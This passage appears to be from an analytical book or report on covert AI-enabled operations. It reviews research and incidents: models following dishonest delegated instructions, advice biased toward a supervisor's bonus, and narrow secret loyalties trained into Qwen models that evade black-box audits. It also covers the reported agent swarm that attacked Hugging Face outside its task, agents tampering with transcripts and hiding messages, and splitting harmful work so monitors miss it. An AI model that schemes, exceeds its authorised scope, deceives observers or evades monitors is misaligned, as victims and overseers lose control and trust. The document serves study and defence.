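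### Fewer people who could talk

A scheme is harder to keep secret when it has many accomplices. Suppose each one has a 1% chance of exposing it in a given year, whatever the others do. With 5 accomplices, the probability that the scheme stays secret for the year is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. With 100, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Over five years, these probabilities fall to about 78% and less than 1%.

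The 1% is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Yearly chance that each person exposes the scheme | Secrecy with 5 people | With 20 people | With 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |

If accomplices are very loyal or very frightened, even 100 of them will probably keep a secret for a year, so a director gains little secrecy by replacing them with agents.

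The calculation also assumes that everyone is equally likely to talk and decides independently. But a clerk who handles one form has less to reveal than the director's deputy, and people react to the same events. A brutal order might turn dozens of accomplices against the scheme at once, and a credible threat might keep them all quiet. If leaks cluster like this, a large scheme survives more often than the formula predicts for the same average risk. In the extreme case, if all 100 people always act together, the chance of secrecy is 99%.

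A bigger weakness is that the formula leaves out any risk from the agents. An agent is unlikely to call a journalist, but its instructions, replies and tool calls exist in writing, often on a provider's servers, whereas a spoken order to an employee may leave no trace. For a five-person scheme to be as risky as the 100-person one, these logs would need about a 61.5% chance of exposing it each year, since 95% × 38.5% is about 37%. Whether that is realistic depends on how well providers monitor accounts, and on whether the director uses a provider at all. The surveillance system in Mali runs on local models, so its operators presumably hold any logs.

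Providers can also train models to refuse. This could be a stronger safeguard than human conscience, because a hundred sub-agents running on the same model share its training. If the model reliably refuses a task, the director can't find a more willing copy. But if the model complies, probably none of the hundred will refuse.

A reader who commented on the online version of *AI-enabled coups* argued that trying to seize power through AI systems could make it very easy for misaligned systems, whose goals differ from the director's, to take power for themselves. The risk arises because the director has to trust the systems and has few people left to keep them in check.

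### Cheating through an agent

Delegation could increase dishonesty because people might ask for more of it, or because agents might be more likely to carry it out. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested both possibilities in 13 experiments, reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*.

Most of these experiments used a dice game. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one US cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35 and the highest possible total was 60, so cheating could gain a participant at most 25 cents. When people reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest.

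Other participants had a simple program report for them. Some wrote explicit rules, such as which number to report after a three, and about 75% asked for honest reports. Others chose one of three sets of example data for the program to learn from, and about half chose the honest set. The last group set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and only about 15% chose full accuracy. In a second experiment, participants could decide whether to delegate. About half did, and their choices were much like those in the first experiment.

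The dial let people profit from a lie without having to spell it out. Anyone who set it even one notch away from full accuracy counted as partly dishonest, so the 15% figure doesn't mean that the other 85% were outright cheats. Still, a mining company that asks for "friendlier coverage" is in a similar position to someone who turns the dial, because the request contains no lie and leaves the recipient to work out what the company wants.

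People cheated less when they had to write out what they wanted. In the third study, 390 participants wrote instructions for both human and AI agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for humans and those for AI.

Köbis and colleagues compared human and AI agents in the dice game and in a second task, where the agents reported a participant's earnings for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Human agents followed only about 25 to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though they lost money by refusing. The AI models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) followed about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the dice game. Köbis and colleagues suggest that the models may have been more cautious about tax because the norms against evading it are well known.

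The researchers then added warnings to the models' instructions. In the dice game, a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity had little effect on any model except GPT-4. The most effective warning explicitly prohibited misreporting die rolls and came directly after the participant's instructions. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to stop covert direction with a general rule, because someone would have to foresee and explicitly prohibit each kind of dishonesty.

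The rate at which agents obey dishonest directors in real operations may differ from the 60 to 95% found here. The four models are old by 2026 standards, and newer ones may refuse more often, although the oldest of the four, GPT-4, responded best to warnings. The stakes were also tiny, and a model that will misreport a die roll for a few cents might still refuse to write false testimony for the United Nations.

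Delegation can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes this result in a game where a group must cooperate to avoid a shared loss. The effect of delegation probably depends on the task and on how people give their instructions.

A dishonest director can also look for a more compliant agent. When participants in a supplementary experiment chose agents based on their past reports, they preferred dishonest ones, and they were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Similarly, a director who meets refusals from one provider's model can switch to another, and some models run on the director's own computers.

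### Advice that favours the supervisor

An agent may also serve someone's private interests without being asked. In *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026), eight models advised a fictional company whose chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income, the profit from its ordinary business, reached $9.8 million. The forecast was $40,000 above this target in half the trials and $30,000 below it in the other half.

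The models had to recommend how much to spend on a research project, a marketing campaign or new equipment. Cutting the research or marketing would raise operating income above the target but could reduce future growth. The equipment purchase did not affect operating income, so it served as a control. Every model received instructions to be objective and two sentences stating whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an external auditor.

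So and Imas scored each recommendation from 0 (fund the investment fully) to 100 (cut it completely). Over 5,757 trials, the models recommended deeper cuts to research and marketing when the bonus was at risk:

| Whom the model reported to | Increase in cuts when the bonus was at risk |
|---|---|
| Chief executive | 8.1 points |
| Board | 3.5 points |
| External auditor | 4.3 points |

The bonus made no detectable difference to the equipment purchase. Any adviser might reasonably react to an income shortfall, so the important figure is the 3.8-point gap between models that reported to the chief executive and those that reported to the auditor. This gap is fairly weak evidence by itself, because chance would produce one at least this large about 6.5% of the time if the reporting line had no effect. The difference was clearer when So and Imas compared the chief executive's advisers with the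 other two groups combined.

A follow-up with four models is more convincing, because it changed only who would receive the bonus. All the models reported to the chief executive. Their recommended cuts rose by 12.2 points when the bonus would go to the chief executive and by 4.2 points when it would go to another executive.

Another follow-up gave the models a figure for the future value the company would lose. So and Imas report a gap of 7.8 points between the chief executive's advisers and the auditor's, but they left out one model, DeepSeek R1, after seeing that its results ran strongly in the opposite direction. With DeepSeek R1 included, the gap was 4.2 points. Most of the 7.8-point gap came from the auditor's advisers, which recommended smaller cuts when the bonus was at risk, while the chief executive's advisers barely changed their recommendations.

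In the main experiment, five of the eight models recommended significantly deeper cuts when they reported to the chief executive and the bonus was at risk. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and o4-mini did not. Five out of eight is a poor guide to how common the behaviour is among current models. After pilot tests, So and Imas deliberately included models they expected to be more and less responsive, and several were already old when the main trials took place in April 2026.

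The behaviour would be hard to detect from a supervisor's instructions, because the chief executive never asked for anything improper, and the advice itself may not reveal much either. In its written reasoning for one trial, the model calculated that cutting research would secure the bonus and noted that the bonus should not be the main consideration. The recommendation that reached the chief executive mentioned neither point and justified the cut with execution risk and near-term returns. So and Imas don't claim that the model hid anything on purpose, since a short recommendation always omits some of the reasoning. Still, a board member who read the recommendation would have had no reason to suspect a conflict of interest, which a human adviser might have had a legal duty to disclose.

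A model can show this kind of favouritism only if it knows about its supervisor and what the supervisor stands to gain. A sub-agent given only one paragraph about import rules knows neither. A director who hides from the agents therefore gives up any loyalty they might have shown without being asked.

The most effective remedy in the experiment was again a specific instruction. When So and Imas told the models that the bonus was a conflict of interest and must not influence their recommendation, the effect of the threatened bonus fell from 9.7 points to 1.9 in the four models they could compare. A general instruction to identify conflicts reduced the effect by only about a quarter, and that estimate is very uncertain.

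### What Claude refused, and what happened next

Real operators also met refusals, but few seem to have given up because of them. Anthropic describes several cases in its September 2026 report where Claude refused a request or raised a concern:

| Operation | What Claude refused or questioned | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-04001, Central African Republic | Naming real people as militants to prompt security action against them | The operator switched to claims from anonymous sources |
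| GTG-84005, Malaysia | A dossier it identified as material for political defamation, and language that evoked a psychological operation | The operator negotiated milder wording and kept building |
| A Russian state-media operation | Claims it marked as unverified | The operator told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed |
| GTG-14021, Chinese dissidents | A weekly "stability maintenance" report | After further prompting, it produced guidance that named ten people |
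| GTG-34007, Iran | Explicit requests for profiling and propaganda | The operators still obtained surveillance software |
| GTG-14010, Uyghurs in Syria | Covert interrogation and fake personas on a large scale | Anthropic doesn't say |

The refusal in the Central African Republic may have mattered most, because security forces might have arrested or killed the people named. The version with anonymous sources was presumably less dangerous to them, but Anthropic doesn't say whether readers could still identify them.

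In several of these cases, Claude objected to something visible in the request, and the operator then changed the request but not its purpose. A human employee who had refused to name the militants would have remembered this when the second version arrived and known enough to warn someone. An agent may have no record of the first request. A refusal by an agent therefore hinders a director less than a refusal by an employee, unless the provider tracks refusals across sessions.

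An agent won't necessarily refuse to serve a director's purpose when it has information about that purpose. Some operators stated their aims openly and still got help. Anthropic mentions no refusal in the UAE-linked case, although the operator's standing instructions spelled out the mission. The people who impersonated the Iranian activist told the agent in Persian that it was now that person. The man in Bangladesh had "fake news" in his program's file name, though Claude may never have received it.

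These cases can't show how often agents refuse. An operator who gave up after a firm refusal on the first day would probably never have become a case study, so the report likely over-represents operators who got around refusals.

Anthropic doesn't describe Claude alerting anyone in any of the nine influence cases. Two of the investigations began with tips from outsiders, and the company's own detection systems and investigators found the other cases. The agents exposed their directors only by leaving written evidence that other people could read.

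### When the loyalty is trained in

In all these operations, the director controlled the agents through instructions that the provider could read. Someone who can influence a model's training could instead give it a *secret loyalty*, making it favour a particular person or group without disclosing it. Davidson and colleagues consider this one of the main ways that AI could make a coup easier, because a model could pass its safety tests, be deployed in an army or ministry, and only then act for the person who had tampered with it.

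The director of such a model would not need to send it orders. Its users might be honest people with ordinary requests, so their instructions would contain no sign of the director. Even the provider might not know about the loyalty if a few employees had installed it.

A secret loyalty is more flexible than an ordinary *backdoor*, which links a fixed trigger to a fixed response. For example, a model with a backdoor might praise a politician whenever a user types a particular phrase about the sunset. A fully loyal model would recognise many kinds of opportunity to help the politician, without a prepared response for each.

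Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, gave models a limited secret loyalty to test whether auditors could detect it. They modified three of Alibaba's open Qwen models, with sizes of 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, to make each loyal to one politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the model was supposed to encourage violence, sabotage or terrorism. In all other conversations, it was supposed to behave like a normal assistant.

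The researchers tested each model on 200 conversations that met these conditions. The smallest model showed the loyal behaviour in 70.0% of them, the middle one in 69.5% and the largest in 70.0%. The behaviour appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user did not hold such views, and in at most 1% of conversations where a different politician would have benefited.

Another AI model classified the conversations. Its labels matched human labels in 45 of the 50 cases the researchers checked. All five errors were false alarms, so the true rates are probably slightly lower.

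### Looking for a loyalty without knowing the beneficiary

Lamerton and Roger then tried to detect the loyalty with *black-box* audits, in which the auditor can send text to a model and read its output but can't examine its internal workings. They used five static tests, with prompts written in advance that did not adapt to the model's answers. One test asked the model about its loyalties. Another gave the model the beginning of an incriminating answer to continue. Each test produced 30 responses per model at each level of the auditors' knowledge.

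| What the auditors knew | Responses that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| That models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| That models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The conditions that activated the loyalty, but not the beneficiary | 0% |
| The beneficiary, but not the conditions | 0–17%, depending on the test and model |

Thirty responses without a detection could occur even if the true detection rate were about 10%. But the first three rows cover 1,350 responses from the three models, so the failure is unlikely to be due to chance. Petri, an open-source tool in which an AI agent holds adaptive conversations with the model under test, did no better at these levels, and its scores for the modified models were close to those for unmodified ones.

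Lamerton and Roger say detection was low even when the auditors knew the beneficiary. This is true of individual responses, but an auditor can ask more than one question. If 10% of responses reveal a loyalty and each response is independent, at least one of 30 will reveal it about 96% of the time. The auditor would still have to recognise that response, which was easier for researchers who had built the loyalty themselves. It is much harder to suspect the right person in the first place.

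An auditor could work through a list of possible beneficiaries. Testing 50 of them under 20 possible activating conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 20,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search impractical for even a moderately broad list, although a large AI company might be able to afford one of this size. The search would fail if the real beneficiary was not on the list.

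The auditor would also need to test an unmodified model for comparison, since ordinary models can give suspicious answers to extreme prompts. When Petri had full information about the beneficiary and the conditions, the smallest modified model appeared loyal in 40% of 20 conversations, but the unmodified version appeared loyal in 70%. Substituting other politicians' names gave a clearer comparison. In a static test of the 7-billion-parameter model, 18% of responses showed loyalty to the real beneficiary, compared with 4 to 8% for four other politicians.

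Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful conversations with ordinary ones in three proportions. They drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture and had an AI model rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5.

| Harmful share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Harmful conversations among them |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

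Even one correctly flagged conversation could be enough to start an investigation, and the auditors did not need to know who the beneficiary was to use this method. But the counts are tiny, and a sample of 100 from the first mixture would contain about 12 harmful conversations on average, so probably more than half of them did not get the top rating.

It also went to two harmless conversations in each sample, a false-alarm rate of about 2%. If that rate held and only one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, investigators would face about 200 false alarms for each harmful conversation. Lamerton and Roger also warn that a sophisticated attacker might be able to disguise the data to pass inspection.

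Inspection is mainly an option for whoever trains the model. A ministry that downloads an open model usually can't examine everything that went into it, so it may have to rely on tests of the model itself.

### One politician and three small models

The experiment shows that somebody can build a narrow loyalty into a model that common black-box tests miss. It is weaker evidence about the large models that companies and governments rely on, because all three test models were fairly small open models from one family. The behaviour was equally common across a twentyfold range of sizes, which is some evidence that size alone would not prevent it. But leading providers train and test their models further, and Lamerton and Roger did not examine whether the loyalty would survive that.

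They also tested only one kind of loyalty, which concerned a single politician and consisted of encouraging words in a chat. An agent that secretly steered government contracts towards a company would have to recognise opportunities over many steps and act on them without arousing suspicion. The experiment doesn't show that anyone can train a model to do this.

The loyalty was also unreliable in conversations unlike those in the main test. Even when Petri had full information and tried to trigger the loyal behaviour, it appeared in only 40 to 50% of conversations with the three models. Lamerton and Roger think an attacker with more resources and better data could improve on this.

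A loyalty that is harder to find may also be less useful. If a model helps its director only in one rare situation, auditors are unlikely to encounter it by accident, but the director rarely benefits. A broader loyalty would be more useful to the director but easier for auditors to notice. Nobody has yet measured this trade-off, because the experiment tested only narrow loyalties.

Auditors with access to a model's internal workings might do much better. In earlier research that Lamerton and Roger cite, Marks and colleagues recovered hidden objectives by analysing a model's internal activity, while direct questions failed under realistic conditions. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that fairly simple measurements of internal activity could detect some backdoors. Lamerton and Roger did not try such methods on their own models, so it is unknown whether those methods would reveal a secret loyalty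 or its beneficiary.

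## What goes wrong when the agents work together

A director can lose control of agents even when none of them is secretly loyal to anyone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the failures of groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with partly different goals reach a result that could have been better for one of them without being worse for the others. In collusion, agents cooperate where people did not want them to.

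Agents run by one person usually share a goal, so their typical problem is miscoordination. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated it with two GPT-3.5 models, one trained on American driving rules (pull over to the right for an ambulance) and one on Indian rules (pull over to the left). The trained pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained models. Each model followed a sound rule, but the two rules conflicted. Although GPT-3.5 is old, a newer model would still have to find out which rule the other one follows.

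Agents that share a goal also fail to reach it when errors build up along a chain of agents or when limits drop out of their instructions. These problems fit loosely under miscoordination, although Hammond and colleagues treat incompetence separately, as something that can contribute to any of the failures.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a job has 50 steps, each step succeeds 98% of the time, and any failure ruins the result. The chance that the whole job succeeds is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. An error does less damage when the agents work in parallel, because a wrong price for one garden chair doesn't affect the prices of the others.

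Checking can restore most of the lost reliability. The table assumes that a check follows every step, that the agent repeats any step that fails the check, and that the check never rejects good work.

| Share of errors the check catches | Chance that all 50 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

These figures depend on the check using evidence that the worker did not supply. A second agent that reads only the first agent's summary has no such evidence. Because the agents in GTG-1002 fabricated findings, the operators had to check every result, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks.

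*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tested what a summary can leave out. An orchestrator that opened a forged file itself noticed that the file had no stated origin and almost never accepted its claim. When a weaker model read the file and reported back, it mentioned the missing origin in only 96 of 180 reports, and the orchestrator accepted the claim 75 times. A sub-agent as strong as the orchestrator added no errors. The comparison isn't even, since the sub-agents wrote summaries while the model working alone chose between two named answers. Still, it suggests that a director who uses cheaper sub-agents may lose warnings that a better model would have acted on.

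METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a real example from its own analysis. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and only six days at OpenAI's offices, so they gave much of the reading to agents, which often managed sub-agents. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The investigators did not notice the missing data for some time, and they expect that other errors remain.

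### Instructions that lose their limits

Suppose the furniture manager allows the orchestrator to email ten Polish retailers in total. The orchestrator divides the country among five sub-agents and tells each one that it may email up to ten. Together they could email fifty retailers, even though each sub-agent followed its instructions.

When one agent briefs another, it can leave out any part of a limit on the task. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) scores these handoffs on five parts: the instruction to stop, the condition that must be met first, the forbidden action, what to do instead, and who set the rule. For example, "Do not email anyone until the lawyer approves the text; if she is away, save a draft" might reach a sub-agent as "legal review is still open". The sub-agent could read that as background information and send the email.

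A sub-agent that works only from its brief can't fill in what the brief leaves out. In the system that *AppSci-Bench* (2026) describes, the orchestrator sometimes left out of the brief rules, test conditions or answers from the people who wanted the software, and some of the resulting programs failed outright. *AppSci-Bench* separates these cases from ones where the orchestrator never had the information and ones where the sub-agent had it but still made a mistake. A director who sees only the failed result can't easily tell which happened.

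Limits are more likely to get lost when instructions pass through a longer chain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates that if each handoff loses 3% of what the person intended, five handoffs lose about 14% and ten lose about 26%. The 3% is an assumption, and nobody has shown that the loss is the same at every handoff. In the formula, though, the number of layers matters more than the number of agents. At the same rate, the manager's chain of two handoffs would lose about 6%, whether the orchestrator had three sub-agents or thirty.

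A written limit matters less if the sub-agent lacks the means to break it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that summarises documents and so shouldn't inherit permission to change them. Permissions can also fail. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an agent without permission for an action may ask another agent that has it, and that the second agent will tend to treat the request as authorised. Blocking the email account of the manager's orchestrator therefore does little to stop it getting emails sent if one of its sub-agents can send them.

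### Does delegation make harmful work more likely?

In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured whether a model's own limits hold when it delegates work. They gave six models 49 harmful tasks. Each model worked first as a single agent and then as a pair, in which one copy could pass the work to another. The second copy saw only the first copy's brief.

| Model | Fully complied when alone | Second copy fully executed its brief | First copy passed on the harmful intent |
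|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31% | 78% | 65% |
| Qwen3-Max | 14% | 63% | 31% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 37% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 29% | 2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 20% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% | 4% | 6% |

Ying and colleagues conclude that delegation substantially amplifies harm in most of these models. The table is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a brief counted as fully executed even if the first copy had removed the harmful part. Some of GPT-5's 37% may therefore be harmless work, though Ying and colleagues think the rewriting was often incomplete.

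DeepSeek's result holds despite this objection. Its first copy wrote safe briefs for 24% of the tasks. Even if the second copy executed all of those, it must also have executed harmful briefs for at least 53% of the tasks, compared with 31% when the model worked alone. The same calculation gives a minimum of 12% for Qwen, below its single-agent score, and doesn't establish an increase for GPT-5 or Gemini.

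The first copies, unlike the single agents, also had instructions that put them under pressure, such as a deadline, so some of the increase may come from the pressure rather than the delegation. When Ying and colleagues gave the second copy tools, DeepSeek made malicious tool calls in 65% of tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini in 35%, and Claude in none. These results are harder to dismiss as harmless work, but they don't show what delegation added because there was no single agent with the same tools for comparison.

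Remedies did not carry over from one model to another. A measure that made responsibility traceable cut DeepSeek's harmful briefs from 65% to 6%, but it raised GPT-5's full execution from 37% to 53%. A director who switches models partway through a project may therefore change which remedies work.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents carried out a joint attack that no person had assigned them, whereas in the experiments so far a person had set the task that went wrong.

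OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The instructions ruled out other methods. But an estimated 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw, so many agents had impossible tasks.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them used a shared message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. The first message was a request for help with an impossible task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

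Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. Their written reasoning shows that they did not submit these flags because they assumed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI used no such scorer, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. The largest projects on the board were therefore based on one early mistake, which more agents and more messages did not correct.

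The agents formed a hierarchy on their own. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often divided the work further. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator. Other agents acted as recruiters, persuading agents with little computing budget left to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks but produce information for the rest. One recruiter told a reluctant agent that its sacrifice would save hundreds of others. A director who depended on that agent's original task would have lost the work because another agent persuaded it to run the experiment.

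The agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. About 700 took part. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% quickly joined. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period, 97 had expressed interest in the scorer, while only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent. These counts come from METR's analysis agents, and the investigators did not have time to check them in detail.

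Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one noted. METR found one agent that refused to take part because the activity was malicious, and another that avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but continued the intrusion. METR searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for some of these questions, so it may have missed other refusals. Another agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, but first asked the other agents for their consent. The group dropped the plan because of ethical objections.

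The agents did not always coordinate well. They invented commands such as HOLD and VETO to protect shared files, but one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object before it went ahead. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a HOLD. After one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys for checking the signatures. But one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

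Most of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. The agents never found a general way to deceive the scorer during the period METR studied.

### How much a director should infer from it

The conditions were unusual, so a propagandist with a dozen agents on an ordinary commercial account shouldn't expect nine in ten of them to join an attack. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models ran with reduced safeguards. In its longer technical report, OpenAI claims that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. METR did not test this claim, but it thought the missing filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. An OpenAI employee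 also pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases.

The incident is better evidence about supervision. OpenAI ran the test and held the transcripts, yet it missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A director who spends a few minutes a day reading summaries has much less information. If an orchestrator reported only "progress on the scoring problem", the director might not find out about the attack until it was in the news.

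### Coordination that observers can't read

The agents on the message board used an unapproved channel, but they wrote in abbreviated English. Messages would be harder to detect if agents hid them inside text that looked harmless, a technique called *steganography*. For example, two agents might exchange ordinary-looking market reports in which the first letter of each paragraph carried a signal.

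*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani et al., 2024) put this question on the research agenda. It sets out what agents would need in order to collude through hidden messages (steganography) and tests the language models of the time for those abilities. The abilities were limited, though GPT-4 was clearly ahead of earlier models. Hammond and colleagues list steganography as a main form of collusion among AI systems. They add that agents that share a goal can still collude, if people would reject the goal or the method.

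METR has much newer evidence from agents that nobody had asked to hide anything. At least 20% of them expressed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained at least one false record, in which an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. All the false records METR found were small, obvious tests. In the cases METR examined, the agents wrote down their intentions openly, and when they reasoned about tampering, they considered only the scorer they imagined, never human readers.

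This is evidence that agents will work on ways to deceive an observer, but not that they can communicate in a code people can't detect. METR could trace virtually every message to the agent that wrote it. It also acknowledges that more skilful tampering might have left no sign in the transcripts. Any study of secret collusion has this problem, because investigators can count only the attempts that fail or that the agents make little effort to disguise.

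Using agents to watch other agents may not solve the problem. Hammond and colleagues warn that several proposed safety methods depend on AI systems not cooperating with one another. METR's analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. One described an attacker's use of stolen credentials without making clear that it was deceptive. A second agent, asked by METR to review the case, said the first agent might have exaggerated the concern, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the action. METR saw no sign that either had lied. But even an honest reviewer is of little use to a director if it trusts the approval of a group of attackers.

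### What secrecy makes worse

Outsiders often correct mistakes in open operations. If a company's agent confuses two job applicants, the rejected one can write to the company. But someone whom an agent has wrongly put on a secret list of suspects can't object, because they don't know the list exists. Accumulated errors are therefore more dangerous when the people they harm can't find the director. Secrecy makes little difference to errors that only waste the director's money.

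Lost limits are a greater danger, because a covert director may be unable to state them properly. Suppose the manager who plans to threaten struggling suppliers has told the agents that the project is a survey. An instruction never to contact a supplier's bank would make little sense in a survey, and explaining it would reveal the plan. The manager has to leave the limit out or give it without a reason, and an orchestrator that condenses its instructions might well drop a rule that seems to serve no purpose. Concealment also blocks complaints about mistakes, since a retailer that receives fifty emails from invented students can't ring the manager as it could if they came from the furniture company.

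Secrecy also makes conflict harder to settle. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. Restaurants could charge a known customer for this or refuse further bookings, but not if every reservation is under a different false name. Agents may not show restraint on their own. In simulations that Hammond and colleagues describe, agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution, and even the most advanced models avoided exhausting the resource only 54% of the time. Newer models may do better, but it would still be hard for others to rely on promises from agents that hide whom they serve.

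Unplanned coordination is the hazard that secrecy worsens most. Hugging Face could cut off access to its own systems, but only the people running the agents could switch them off, and METR needed OpenAI's records to explain what had happened. The victim of a covert operation may not know whom to contact, and a director who kept few records may be unable to reconstruct the agents' plan. A provider whose models the agents use can close the accounts once it notices. But if the agents run on the director's own computers, the director may be the only person who can stop them, and has a strong reason not to warn the victim.

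## How AI companies detect covert operations

AI providers have to find a covert director's accounts among those of millions of ordinary customers. Both groups make many of the same requests, such as translating a post, summarising articles or writing a program that fills in a form. Providers therefore tend to work in stages. Software checks everything, then larger models and finally people examine what remains. If they confirm a case, the provider may ban the accounts, warn the victims and notify other companies.

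### Checking one request at a time

The first stage is usually a *classifier*, a program that reads a piece of text and returns a score or a category such as "safe" or "unsafe". It has to use little compute because it runs on everything. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) describes a design in which a light model reads each new message along with the conversation so far, and a heavier model checks the suspicious ones. Providers add classifiers as they discover new kinds of misuse. Anthropic did so after GTG-1002 and has since launched a set covering weapons development and high-yield explosives.

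Safeguards work best when the harm is visible in the request. In the GTG-30006 case, an Iranian operator used free accounts to build malware and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. But the operator also split projects into ordinary-looking web-development jobs, and Anthropic found that its safeguards were less consistent when the work came in later, smaller sessions.

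If an operation consists of 200 such tasks and each has a 1% chance of triggering a flag, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. But one flag is weak evidence of an operation. If the classifier wrongly flags one harmless task in 1,000, an innocent customer who sends 200 tasks has an 18% chance of at least one flag.

The operator can also spread the tasks over several accounts. The producer of fake news in Bangladesh used 29. With that many accounts, the chance of at least one flag is still 87%, but each account has only about seven tasks. The provider can expect two flags, probably on different accounts. If it closes both, it removes about 14 tasks and leaves 27 accounts running. A reviewer who opens one flagged account might find four headlines and three image descriptions, and reasonably conclude that the customer writes fiction.

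The calculation assumes that the classifier's decisions are independent. Tasks in a real campaign often resemble one another, so a classifier that misses the first may miss all 200. Either way, the evidence of a campaign is in the combination of tasks, which a check on single requests cannot detect.

### Reading the whole session

A monitor can instead read a complete session, but rereading a long session at every step takes a lot of compute, and most of the text is irrelevant. A model can condense the session first to reduce this work. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested a version of this in which one model quotes relevant passages and another scores the quotes.

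The study tested monitors on 582 conversations in which a user divided a harmful goal into three to thirteen harmless-looking requests, and on 583 harmless conversations for comparison. Each monitor could flag at most 10% of the harmless conversations. The study also recorded whether a monitor's first flag was well timed, meaning that it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. In one example, the agent drafts a deceptive email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and passes on the stolen data at message 68, so a well-timed first flag falls between messages 25 and 68.

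| What the monitor read and scored | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, for the combined intent of the tasks | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation, for the agent's current action | 94% | 43% |
| Quotes extracted from the conversation | 93% | 50% |

Almost all the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps. A provider looking for a campaign can still use an early flag to find the right account. An early flag is a bigger problem if it automatically blocks the work, because the agent hasn't yet done anything harmful and the customer may have an innocent explanation.

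The timing figures also somewhat overstate how well the method works. Pramod and colleagues chose the alarm thresholds that gave the best results on the test data. When they fixed the thresholds beforehand, the share of well-timed flags fell by about 12 percentage points on average. A single AI model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated their tools, and the typical harmful goal had only seven parts. A campaign that runs for months would be harder to follow.

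The model that prepares the summary may leave out the one fact that matters, as METR's analysis agents did when they worked through the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack.

### Following a user across sessions

An operator can defeat a monitor that keeps no information from earlier sessions by starting a new session for every task. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much keeping this information improves detection. Its score is the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

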